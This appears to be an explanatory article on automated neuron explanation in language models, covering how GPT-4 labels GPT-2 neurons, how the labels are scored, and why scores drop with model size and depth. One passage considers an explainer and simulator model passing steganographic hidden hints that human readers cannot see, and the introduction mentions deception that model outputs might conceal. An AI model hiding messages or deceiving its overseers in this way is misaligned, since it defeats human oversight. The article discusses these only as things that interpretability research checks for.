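# Polysemantic neurons and automated neuron explanation scores across model sizes

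## Neurons, features and the question of size

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Its internal units, called neurons, have no labels, and automated neuron explanation is an attempt to generate labels by machine. One language model (the explainer model) is given passages that strongly activate a neuron in another model (the subject model), and generates a short description of what the passages have in common. A score then measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activity. Some neurons are hard to describe this way because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

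In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method by having GPT-4 describe every neuron of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a 2019 model. Until then, researchers had mostly inspected neurons by hand, which OpenAI pointed out does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The company eventually wanted to examine its largest models for safety problems before and after release, since a model's outputs might not reveal deception or a biased rule of thumb. But it reported that the method worked poorly on larger models.

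### What a neuron computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total for each position, and the next layer takes that total as its input.

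The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, write the step that produces their values as

m = φ(W·h + b)

Here h is the vector that arrives at one token position, W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The result m is the activation vector, and each of its coordinates is one neuron.

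Suppose a made-up neuron has two inputs, weights of 3 and −1, an offset of −0.5, and a φ that replaces negative numbers with zero. On a token where h is (1, 2), the sum is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. On a token where h is (0, 2), the sum is −2.5, so the activation is 0. Real neurons compute their activations the same way, but with many more inputs and usually a smoother φ. In Pythia, a family of research models that EleutherAI released in 2023, a neuron has 512 inputs in the 70-million-parameter model and 4,096 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

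A second matrix then turns m back into a vector of the original width, which is added to the running total. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also describes the whole operation neuron by neuron. In this view, a neuron's input weights hold a learned pattern, its activation measures how well the incoming vector matches that pattern, and its output weights determine what the neuron adds to the total when it is active.

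Some models use a gated version of this. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024), the activation is a product of two factors, SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z), where z is the incoming vector and SiLU is another smooth nonlinear function. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can have large positive or large negative activations. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes every neuron twice, once for its most positive activations and once for its most negative. One neuron in the paper has its most negative activations on passages about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive on passages that mention, for instance, the east coast or the eastern Sierra.

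The coordinates of m are a more sensible place to look for meaning than those of h, because φ treats each coordinate on its own. Rotating m would therefore change the computation. The vectors that travel between layers could be rotated, with the weights adjusted to match, and the model should work just as before. Researchers call coordinates like those of m a privileged basis. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) reserve the word "neuron" for the values immediately after φ. They tested the idea on compound words such as "social security" and found that the 50 best single neurons in a layer identified them more accurately than the 50 best directions made from random mixtures of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also take neurons as their units in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, but they acknowledge that the concepts a network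 uses need not line up with individual neurons.

A neuron has a separate activation at each token of a text, which depends on that token and everything before it. Choi and colleagues ran a large collection of web text and chat conversations through the model in passages of up to 95 tokens. For each neuron, they ranked the passages by the highest activation in each and kept those at the top as the neuron's top-activating excerpts. A single token with a high activation is enough to put a passage among them, even if the neuron is inactive on all the others.

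### Two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in French". Gurnee and colleagues define it more narrowly as a property that most people would recognise, which excludes properties people have no concept for. They note that the field has not settled on a definition. A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones.

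Choi and colleagues show a neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that looks monosemantic. The excerpts all concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In one, a user asks for a Python function that calculates an "upper confidence bound", a standard tool in the field. Another discusses the settings of the Q-learning algorithm, and a third is about learning to steer a vehicle. The automatic description is "technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by a few examples, and a human expert wrote a similar one. The automatic description scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that the activations predicted from the description match the real ones perfectly. However, the excerpts show only the neuron's strongest activations, and Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker ones.

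The Pythia neuron 70M.L1.N111 shows how much the range of text examined can matter. Its name gives the model (Pythia 70M), the layer (1, counting from 0) and the neuron's number within the layer. Gurnee and colleagues were searching for neurons that detect particular compound words, and many candidates seemed to do so almost perfectly. They then recorded the activations over a much wider range of text, about 300 million tokens. N111 fired on many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its activation therefore gives the rest of the network no clear signal about which of these is present.

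In a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, N111 looks quite different. In 16 of its top 20 excerpts, it fires on the fragment "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* (beauty). Anyone who read only those 20 excerpts would take N111 for a detector of one German word fragment, and could write a description that fits most of them. The larger sample gives a narrower picture of the neuron here. The top 20 excerpts from 10 billion tokens are a more extreme selection than the top 20 from 300 million, and a single stimulus can account for nearly all of them.

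The line between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons is partly a matter of judgement. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons faceted rather than polysemantic, because those things share a meaning. A neuron that fires on dice and poetry is polysemantic. They concede that "shared meaning" has no formal definition. It is also very hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because a rare second feature could stay hidden in billions of tokens. One of their best candidates, a neuron for French text, also fires on French names in passages that are not in French.

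In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. The features then overlap and interfere with each other.

Superposition in a layer's neurons makes some of them polysemantic because the layer has fewer neurons than features. A polysemantic neuron is not by itself proof of superposition, however, because a layer with as many neurons as features could still spread each feature over several neurons.

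### Parameters, layers and neurons

A "larger model" can have more parameters, more layers or more neurons. Parameters are all the learned numbers in a model, including the attention and MLP weights. The number of layers is the model's depth. The number of neurons is the number of layers multiplied by the number of neurons in each, which comes to 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 for Llama-3.1-8B. The three measures usually rise together, but not in proportion.

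| Model | Year of release | Parameters | Layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 2023 | 70 million | 6 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 410M | 2023 | 410 million | 24 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 2023 | 1 billion | 16 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2023 | 1.4 billion | 24 | 196,608 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 307,200 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2023 | 6.9 billion | 32 | 524,288 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 32 | 458,752 |

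The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest Pythia model, about 43 times as many neurons and about five times as many layers. The number of parameters grows faster than the number of neurons because each neuron in a wider model has more weights.

Parameters, layers and neurons do not always increase together between neighbouring rows. Pythia 1B has fewer layers than Pythia 410M but more neurons. GPT-2 XL has roughly the same number of parameters as Pythia 1.4B, but twice the layers and over 50% more neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has more parameters than Pythia 6.9B but fewer neurons, partly because a gated neuron has two sets of input weights instead of one. Whether neurons get harder to explain "with size" can therefore depend on the measure of size, especially when comparing models from different families.

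Comparisons between models often use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total, because models differ in their number of layers. The twelfth layer, for example, is halfway up Pythia 410M but three quarters of the way up Pythia 1B.

The neuron count also affects how much a single neuron matters. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of one French neuron at zero in Pythia 70M, the model's prediction error on French text rose by 8 per cent on average. In Pythia 6.9B, doing the same to one neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. The cost of describing a model's neurons rises with their number. Choi and colleagues spent about 4.6 cents per neuron, or some $21,000 in total, to describe all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

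These models are small compared with those OpenAI hoped to examine. Dravid and colleagues have since studied neurons in language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and about 2 million neurons.

### The question and three candidate answers

When OpenAI announced its results in 2023, it said that explanations scored poorly on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". That would not explain why later layers are harder. The question is why explanation scores fell as the subject models grew, and whether they still fall when other researchers use other methods on newer models.

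One possible answer is superposition. Larger models may pack more unrelated features into each neuron, so that no short description can cover what the neuron does. If so, their neurons should fire on a wider mix of inputs, regardless of who writes the descriptions.

Another possibility is that larger models represent more abstract features. A neuron might then respond to one coherent property of the text that is hard to see in a handful of excerpts, or that people have no word for. Its excerpts would have something in common, but it would be hard to describe.

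The decline in scores might also come from the method. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and its descriptions were short. The score also depends on which excerpts are used and on how well a model can predict a neuron's activations from its description. If the method is responsible, a better explainer or a better test should raise the scores of the same neurons.

The three answers are compatible, and each could explain part of the decline. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues were still asking which neurons become selective as models grow and which remain in superposition.

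## How a language model explains a neuron and scores the explanation

The scores that fell as models grew depend on choices the researchers made at each step of the scoring procedure. If a description captures what a neuron does, someone who knows nothing else about the neuron should be able to use it to predict when the neuron fires. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both the explainer, which wrote the descriptions, and the simulator, which tested them. The simulator received a description and some text without the activations, and predicted the activations. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

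### From activations to a description

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the method, that the team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and generated each neuron's description from the 20 that activated it most strongly. Strongly activating excerpts worked better than random ones. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random excerpt often gives no evidence of what a neuron responds to.

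In August 2023 the team reported a mistake in this step, in a note that the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The team had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU, the models' nonlinear function φ, instead of the original. In GPT-2 Small, half the activations were off by less than 0.009 and one in a thousand by more than about 0.17. The models behaved very similarly with either version, and errors this small seem unlikely to change which passages activate a neuron most.

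OpenAI also released explanations for GPT-2 Small in July 2023, but it notes that it used a slightly different method, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two public datasets whether the smaller model's neurons are easier to explain.

The explainer's prompt puts each token of an excerpt on its own line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on that token. Raw activations can have any scale, so the team first converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the highest. For a neuron that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't", an excerpt might end with "we" at 0, "won't" at 1 and "stop" at 10.

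Text in this form is hard to read, and later researchers got better descriptions at lower cost by keeping the sentences whole. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI described a prompt that puts markers around the active words, as in "he was <<over the moon>> to find". Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, still offers a modified version of the 2023 format as its *oai_token-act-pair* explanation type.

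### From the description to simulated activations

The simulator's prompt starts with a short summary of the task, including a reminder that most activations will be 0. It then gives a few worked examples, which contain descriptions of other neurons with texts and activations. The prompt ends with the description being tested and a new excerpt, again with one token per line, but the word "unknown" replaces every activation.

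At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, even when the text already contains the next token. The team read GPT-4's probabilities at each "unknown" in this prompt instead of having it write a reply. In the worked examples, the activations are also "unknown" up to some point and then become numbers, so the model gives numbers some probability at each "unknown".

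The calculation then takes the 15 most likely tokens at a place and keeps only the whole numbers from 0 to 10. It divides their probabilities by the sum of those probabilities, so that they add up to 1. The simulated activation s is the expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by probability:

s = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 10·p₁₀

Suppose GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.57 to "0", 0.19 to "8", 0.19 to "9" and 0.05 to "unknown". With "unknown" excluded and the rest rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the simulated activation is 0 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.4. Using only the most likely number, 0, would ignore the 40 per cent chance that the neuron fires strongly.

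This trick gives predictions for a whole excerpt from one prompt. Each prediction is independent of the ones before it, because the prompt contains "unknown" at the earlier tokens too. But the trick needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt itself. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers of the leading closed models do not give access to these. A researcher who uses such a model has to send a separate prompt for every token, which costs several times as much.

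### The correlation score

The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s over all the tokens in the test excerpts:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here i runs over the tokens, and ā and s̄ are the averages of the real and simulated activations. A token increases the numerator when its real and simulated activations are both above or both below their averages, and decreases it when one is above and the other below.

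Suppose a test excerpt has six tokens. The neuron fires on the third and sixth, and the simulator predicts activity on the third and fifth. The real activations average 3, and the simulated ones average 2.5.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Contribution to the numerator | 7.5 | 7.5 | 45.5 | 7.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

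The contributions add up to 45. The squared differences from the average add up to 110 for the real activations and 79.5 for the simulated ones, so the score is 45 / √(110 × 79.5), or about 0.48. Most of the score comes from the third token, where the simulator correctly predicted a strong activation. Removing the false alarm on the fifth token would raise the score to 0.73. Keeping the false alarm but predicting 8 on the sixth token would raise it to 0.84.

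At a correlation of 0.48, the simulated activations account for only about 23 per cent (0.48 squared) of the variance in the real ones, even after the best possible rescaling. At a score of 0.8, they account for 64 per cent.

The score is a correlation, so it measures whether the simulated values rise and fall with the neuron's activations, not whether they have the right size. Doubling all the simulated values or adding 3 to each would leave the score unchanged. The team could therefore compare simulated values on the 0-to-10 scale directly with raw activations. If the simulator predicts 0 for every token, the score is undefined because the predictions don't vary.

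### Top-and-random and random-only scores

The same description can get very different scores on different excerpts. A random-only score uses random excerpts, so it measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activations on ordinary text. But many neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample contains few activations or none, and the score then depends heavily on which excerpts were sampled. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple description that covers everything it responds to in random text.

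For these reasons, Bills and colleagues also reported top-and-random scores, which mix top-activating excerpts with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe this as a way to test the method as if polysemanticity were already solved. To score well, a description has to predict the neuron's strongest activations and distinguish those excerpts from ordinary text. Leaving out the neuron's weaker activations lowers the score only slightly, because the sample contains few of them. Paulo and colleagues agree that oversampling the top excerpts biases the score, but they note that it makes the score less noisy while using little compute.

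The two scores could differ widely for the Pythia neuron N111, which has German words in most of its top excerpts and many unrelated word sequences further down. A description that mentioned only the German words could get a high top-and-random score, but its random-only score would probably be low, because those words rarely appear in random text and the neuron would often fire without them. The OpenAI team similarly published a list of neurons with high scores on random excerpts and labelled them "possibly monosemantic".

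OpenAI found descriptions that scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons. OpenAI says these descriptions cover most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour, which is a narrower claim than explaining the neurons. The great majority of descriptions scored poorly.

### The ablation score

Unlike a correlation, which treats the neuron in isolation, the ablation score measures whether the simulated activations would have the same effect inside the model as the real ones. The researchers first convert the simulated values from the 0-to-10 scale to the neuron's own units. They then replace the neuron's activations with these values, run the rest of GPT-2 XL as usual and compare its predictions with the original ones.

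A prediction is a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so the comparison needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The team used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all the possible tokens. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when no token has a positive probability in both. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the altered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.15.

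The ablation score compares two such divergences:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average divergence from the original predictions when the neuron's activations are replaced with simulated ones. D(mean) is the average divergence when the neuron is fixed at its mean activation, which removes all the information it carries. If D(mean) is 0.020 and D(simulated) is 0.015, the score is 0.25. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means that they work no better than a constant. The score is negative if they change the predictions more than the constant does.

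Dividing by D(mean) puts important and unimportant neurons on the same scale. It also makes the score unstable for a neuron that hardly affects the output, since both divergences are then close to zero. This could be a bigger problem in large models, where a single neuron tends to affect the output less.

Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard of the 2023 paper, but it took too much compute to use throughout. It needs the same simulations as correlation scoring, plus further runs of the subject model with the altered neuron. The paper's team found that correlation was a reasonable proxy and used it for most of its results. That finding supports comparisons between large groups of neurons better than conclusions about any single neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues later found in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that even the most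 confident GPT-4 descriptions had little causal efficacy.

### Checks on explainers, simulators and scores

A low score can result from the neuron, the explainer or the simulator. To separate these causes, Bills and colleagues varied the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model in different experiments. More capable explainers got higher average scores, but scores improved slowly with explainer size. Simulators also improved with size, but Atkinson and Feucht report that even the best did not reach human performance. Some correct descriptions must therefore have scored too low because the simulator applied them poorly. Scores fell steeply as the subject model grew.

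Contractors also wrote descriptions of neurons, and theirs were better than GPT-4's. At least some neurons therefore had a better short description than the one GPT-4 produced, so part of the apparent difficulty of explaining neurons in 2023 came from GPT-4's limits as an explainer.

EleutherAI later ran similar comparisons on features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In its 2024 experiment, models described 350 of these features and one of the researchers described 35, and EleutherAI concluded that the models' descriptions were similar to the human ones. Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers got higher scores, but that the gains levelled off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions were not much better than those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and both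 were about as good as a human's. However, SAE features are easier to describe than neurons, so these results do not show that explainers could describe neurons as well as people could.

The size of the scoring model also continued to matter. When Paulo and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama score the same descriptions, Claude produced higher simulation scores on average. Two studies may therefore report different scores because they used different simulators, even if the neurons and descriptions are equally good. This also applies when a newer study with a stronger simulator reports higher scores than the 2023 paper.

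A description could also score well without being useful to people. The explainer and the simulator were both GPT-4, so a description might contain hidden hints (steganography) that GPT-4 could use but a human reader would not understand. To test for this, the team asked people to choose between descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. Hidden hints are therefore unlikely to explain high scores in general, although people can also prefer a description that merely sounds right.

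The team could also raise scores by having GPT-4 revise its descriptions. GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples to its own description, the researchers ran them through the subject model, and GPT-4 revised the description based on the activations. Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, discovered a "don't stop" neuron. If GPT-4 had first described it as "the word 'stop'", a counterexample such as "the bus stop" would have left the neuron inactive, showing that the description was too broad. Gao was the first on the team to notice that explanations were overly broad.

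*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by breaking a neuron's activity into separate components, grouping these by meaning and repeatedly revising each description using the neuron's activations. The researchers report significantly higher correlations than with descriptions produced in one pass. Revision can therefore find high-scoring descriptions that are hard to find in one attempt.

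Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron in advance, so a low score may mean that the explainer missed a good description or that none exists. The team therefore also created "neuron puzzles" with known answers, where a failure must be due to the explainer. For comparison, they had a person attempt the same puzzles.

A separate 2023 project, SASC, gives an idea of how well language models can do on this kind of test. Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues built artificial text detectors that responded more strongly the closer a text was in meaning to a chosen phrase. Their method was then used to identify each phrase from short texts that produced a strong response. It succeeded for 88 per cent of the detectors, and for about 67 per cent when the researchers restricted the texts it could draw on or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are too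 high, because the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases. The detectors were also easier to explain than many neurons, because each responded to a single meaning that a phrase could express.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI's July 2024 post introduced two scores that require less, detection and fuzzing, in which a language model gives yes-or-no judgments. EleutherAI designed them for SAE features, but they also work for neurons.

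In detection, the judge receives a description and several excerpts, and must pick out those that activate the feature. The excerpts don't mark where the activation might be. For each feature, EleutherAI used 20 random excerpts that did not activate it and 50 that did. It sorted the activating excerpts by activation strength into ten equal groups and took five from each, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The judge received a random mix of five excerpts at a time.

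In fuzzing, each excerpt has markers around some of its tokens, and the judge has to say whether those tokens activated the feature. EleutherAI took seven activating excerpts from each of the ten groups, then marked the active tokens in five and inactive tokens in the other two. In Neuronpedia's current version, according to its *eleuther_fuzz* page, the incorrectly marked examples are instead 100 excerpts that do not activate the feature, with random tokens marked. A judge can sometimes reject such an excerpt by its subject alone, without checking the markers. Fuzzing scores from the two versions may therefore not be comparable.

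Both methods count correct answers. The score is usually balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on the positive and the negative examples:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (true positive rate + true negative rate)

If the judge recognises 40 of the 50 activating excerpts and correctly rejects 12 of the 20 others, the two rates are 0.8 and 0.6 and the score is 0.7. Averaging the rates keeps the larger number of activating excerpts from inflating the score. A judge that answered yes every time would classify 50 of the 70 excerpts correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

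Paulo and colleagues estimated what each method would cost for 100,000 features, with 100 excerpts per feature.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one prompt per excerpt | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one prompt per token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

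At the Llama prices, scoring every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $2,100 by fuzzing and $11,000 by the cheaper kind of simulation. With the savings, researchers can test each description on many more excerpts, including ones that activate the neuron only weakly.

Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, but their scores agree only partly with simulation scores. In the 2024 experiments, the average of a description's detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with its simulation score. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing was closer to simulation than detection was, which makes sense because both fuzzing and simulation depend on identifying the right tokens. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, using 700 excerpts in total. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.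 With so few descriptions, fuzzing's lead could easily be chance, but neither fuzzing nor detection seems worse than simulation by this standard.

Paulo and colleagues defined three other scores. Embedding scoring turns the description and the excerpts into vectors and checks whether the activating excerpts are closer to the description than the other excerpts are. Surprisal scoring checks whether the description makes activating text easier for a language model to predict. Both agreed much less with the human ratings, at 0.32 and 0.34. Intervention scoring measures a feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes, then measure how much more probability a judge assigns to the description when given the altered text instead of normal text.

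A detection or fuzzing score cannot be compared with a correlation. A useless description gets about 0.5 in balanced accuracy and about 0 in correlation, so a 0.7 in detection is much less impressive than a 0.7 in simulation. Rescaling could give useless descriptions the same score on both, but the scores would still measure different things. In the six-token example, the simulator predicted one of the two activations correctly and scored 0.48. A judge in a detection test would get full marks just for saying that the neuron fires somewhere in the excerpt. Detection and fuzzing also do not measure how strongly an active neuron fires, whereas a correlation depends most on the strongest activations.

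## The 2023 finding that scores fall with model size and depth

Most neurons in GPT-2 XL got low correlation scores. Lecture slides from National Taiwan University, *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), give the average score for GPT-4's descriptions as 0.15. For a neuron with that score, the simulated activations account for only about 2 per cent of the variance in the real ones. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores were lower for neurons deeper in the network and for larger subject models.

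### How low the scores were

Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, too few to have much effect on the average. Even if they had all scored 1, they would have contributed only about 0.003 to the average for the whole model. Few neurons scored just below 0.8 either, since a score of 0.718 beat roughly 98.5 per cent of neurons.

OpenAI says that most of the neurons with high explanation scores were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones well.

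In one example from the Taiwanese slides, GPT-4 described a neuron as responding to "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". The slides present this description as a success, but it scored only 0.42. Another neuron's description, "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", scored 0.14, which is close to the average. The human explanation was much simpler, that the neuron responds when there is a spelling mistake earlier in the text. GPT-4 also described a neuron as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessives, when the human explanation was that it responds to a broken pattern. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates that kind of neuron with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5.

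Each of these neurons seems to respond to a single pattern that can be described in a few words. GPT-4 missed the patterns because they lie in how the tokens relate to each other, not in the tokens themselves. A bad description is therefore not enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic. But we can't infer how common such failures were from two hand-picked neurons.

Human descriptions scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4's. An explainer as good as the people OpenAI hired would therefore have raised the average by about a fifth and still left it very low. However, the human average is for GPT-2 only, so it does not show whether people's descriptions would also have scored lower on larger models.

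### Scores by layer

Scores in GPT-2 XL got lower in later layers, although Atkinson and Feucht found the top-and-random scores more encouraging. The decline was probably not steady. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, which they use as the starting point for an experiment on mixtures of neurons. This is almost the same as the average for the whole model, even though layer 10 is about a fifth of the way up the model's 48 layers. If scores had fallen in a straight line, the model's average would match the score of its middle layers, and layer 10 would be clearly above it. A straight line that fits these two averages would fall by less than 0.01 between the first layer and the last, even allowing for rounding. Either the scores did not start falling at the first layer, or the two averages come from different samples of neurons or excerpts.

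The SASC project described features inside BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores became worse in later layers there too. SASC used GPT-3 instead of GPT-4. Its score measures how much more strongly a feature responds to text written to fit the description than to unrelated text, whereas OpenAI's score is a correlation. The decline with depth is therefore not limited to GPT-4 or to OpenAI's way of scoring.

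Researchers extracted the features in BERT, which were not single neurons, with an early form of the dictionary methods that later led to sparse autoencoders. These methods are meant to separate the meanings that a neuron mixes together, so the BERT result is some evidence that polysemantic neurons are not the whole reason for the decline, although the extracted features may still have been mixed.

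SASC has its own weakness that could produce the same pattern. It infers what a feature responds to from short word sequences, and its success depends heavily on their length. A feature in a late layer might need a paragraph of context to become active. It would respond weakly to a phrase of three or four words, and SASC would describe it poorly even if a person could describe it easily.

### Predicting a neuron from the current token

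A low score in a later layer could mean that the neuron depends on context that GPT-4 failed to notice. Bills and colleagues' token-lookup baseline, a simple comparison, bears on this. It stores the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary across a body of text. It then predicts the neuron's activation on a token in new text by looking up that token's average, ignoring everything before it.

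On the text that supplied the averages, no other rule that uses only the current token can get a higher correlation. The score of the table on that text is

r = √(variance between tokens / total variance)

where the variance between tokens is the part of the neuron's variance that remains when the token's average replaces each activation. If a neuron always has the same activation on the same token, the table scores 1. The more the activation depends on earlier words, the lower the table scores.

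A hypothetical neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't". A text has 20 tokens, four of which are "stop", and the neuron's activation is 10 on the two that follow "don't" and 0 everywhere else. The table holds the average, 5, for "stop" and 0 for every other token, and it scores √(80/180), or about 0.67. If only one of the four follows "don't", the table holds 2.5 for "stop" and its score drops to 0.46. The description "the word 'stop'" would do no better than the table in either case. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" could score 1 in both if the simulator applied it correctly.

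In the first layer, attention has brought in information from other tokens only once, so the current token should predict many neurons' activations well. Later layers receive vectors that attention has updated many times. Pichat and colleagues list several neurons from the 2023 paper that a lookup table would predict badly. One fires on "together" only when "get" comes before it, and another fires on "had" in passages about how things could have been different. A third fires where the next token is likely to be "from", so the current token matters only insofar as it helps predict the next one.

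The layer-by-layer comparison also included a third method, in which GPT-4 described the tokens with the highest averages in the table and the researchers scored that description. The description contains no information that is missing from the table, so any gap between their scores shows how much is lost when GPT-4 puts the table into words and the simulator turns the words back into numbers. The gap between the scores of GPT-4's two descriptions shows whether seeing the tokens in context helped.

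The comparison can therefore help explain why scores decline with depth. If the table's scores fall along with those of GPT-4's ordinary descriptions, later neurons depend more on context and the descriptions don't make up for it. If the table's scores stay steady while the descriptions' scores fall, a very simple rule still works in the later layers, and the explainer or the simulator is causing the decline. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores for GPT-4's method fall with depth, but they don't give scores for the three methods in each layer.

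GPT-4's descriptions of some neurons clearly captured context. Bills and colleagues' list of contributions says that Dan Mossing, who ran the baseline experiments, used the comparison with tokens to find many non-trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes. OpenAI also published a list, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, of groups of neurons that GPT-4 explained well from their activations but that tokens explained badly.

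### Larger subject models

Explanation scores fall as the subject model gets larger, but the sources give little indication of how much. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet", which suggests a large drop but could describe a fall by a third or by nine tenths. The Decoder's news report, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, says that the method worked worse on larger models. None of these sources, including OpenAI's announcement, gives the range of sizes or the score at each size. They also don't say whether the top-and-random scores fell as fast as the random-only ones. If only the random-only scores fell, that would suggest that GPT-4 could still describe the strongest activations in larger models but had trouble with the weaker ones.

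Much of the 2023 work used OpenAI's own GPT-2 models. These share a design and training text, so the decline in scores could be specific to that series. They are also small. Atkinson and Feucht mention an estimate of about 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4, the explainer, which would make it more than a thousand times as large as GPT-2 XL. The leading models of 2026 are also far larger than GPT-2 XL, and the decline might continue or level off at that scale.

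*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) cites earlier work on sparse autoencoders in which the number of interpretable features dropped dramatically as the model under study became deeper. This suggests that the problem of size is not limited to neurons or to GPT-2. But sparse autoencoders must be trained separately for each model, which Bai and Ma point out gets harder at larger sizes, so the drop may partly reflect worse autoencoders.

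The size results also depend on a single leading explainer, GPT-4. If neurons in larger models respond to subtler patterns, GPT-4 might miss more of these patterns, and scores would fall even though good descriptions existed. Researchers could test this by describing the neurons of several subject models with both a weak and a strong explainer. If the strong explainer narrowed the gap between small and large subject models, part of the decline would come from the explainer. Bills and colleagues found that scores rose slowly as explainers improved, but a rise in the average doesn't show whether larger models benefited more than smaller ones.

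A larger model usually predicts text better than a smaller one after the same amount of training, so its neurons could differ because it has learned more rather than because it has more of them. Jeff Wu, one of the project's leaders, ran separate experiments on the subject model's training time. Such experiments can keep the numbers of layers and neurons fixed, so any change in the scores during training would have to come from what the model had learned. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Atkinson and Feucht's notes report Wu's results. OpenAI says it got higher scores from models trained with different activation functions, so the number of parameters alone does not determine how easy a model's neurons are to explain.

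### Separating size from depth

OpenAI suggested that scores fall with model size because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, so this could lower their average score even if no individual layer became harder to explain.

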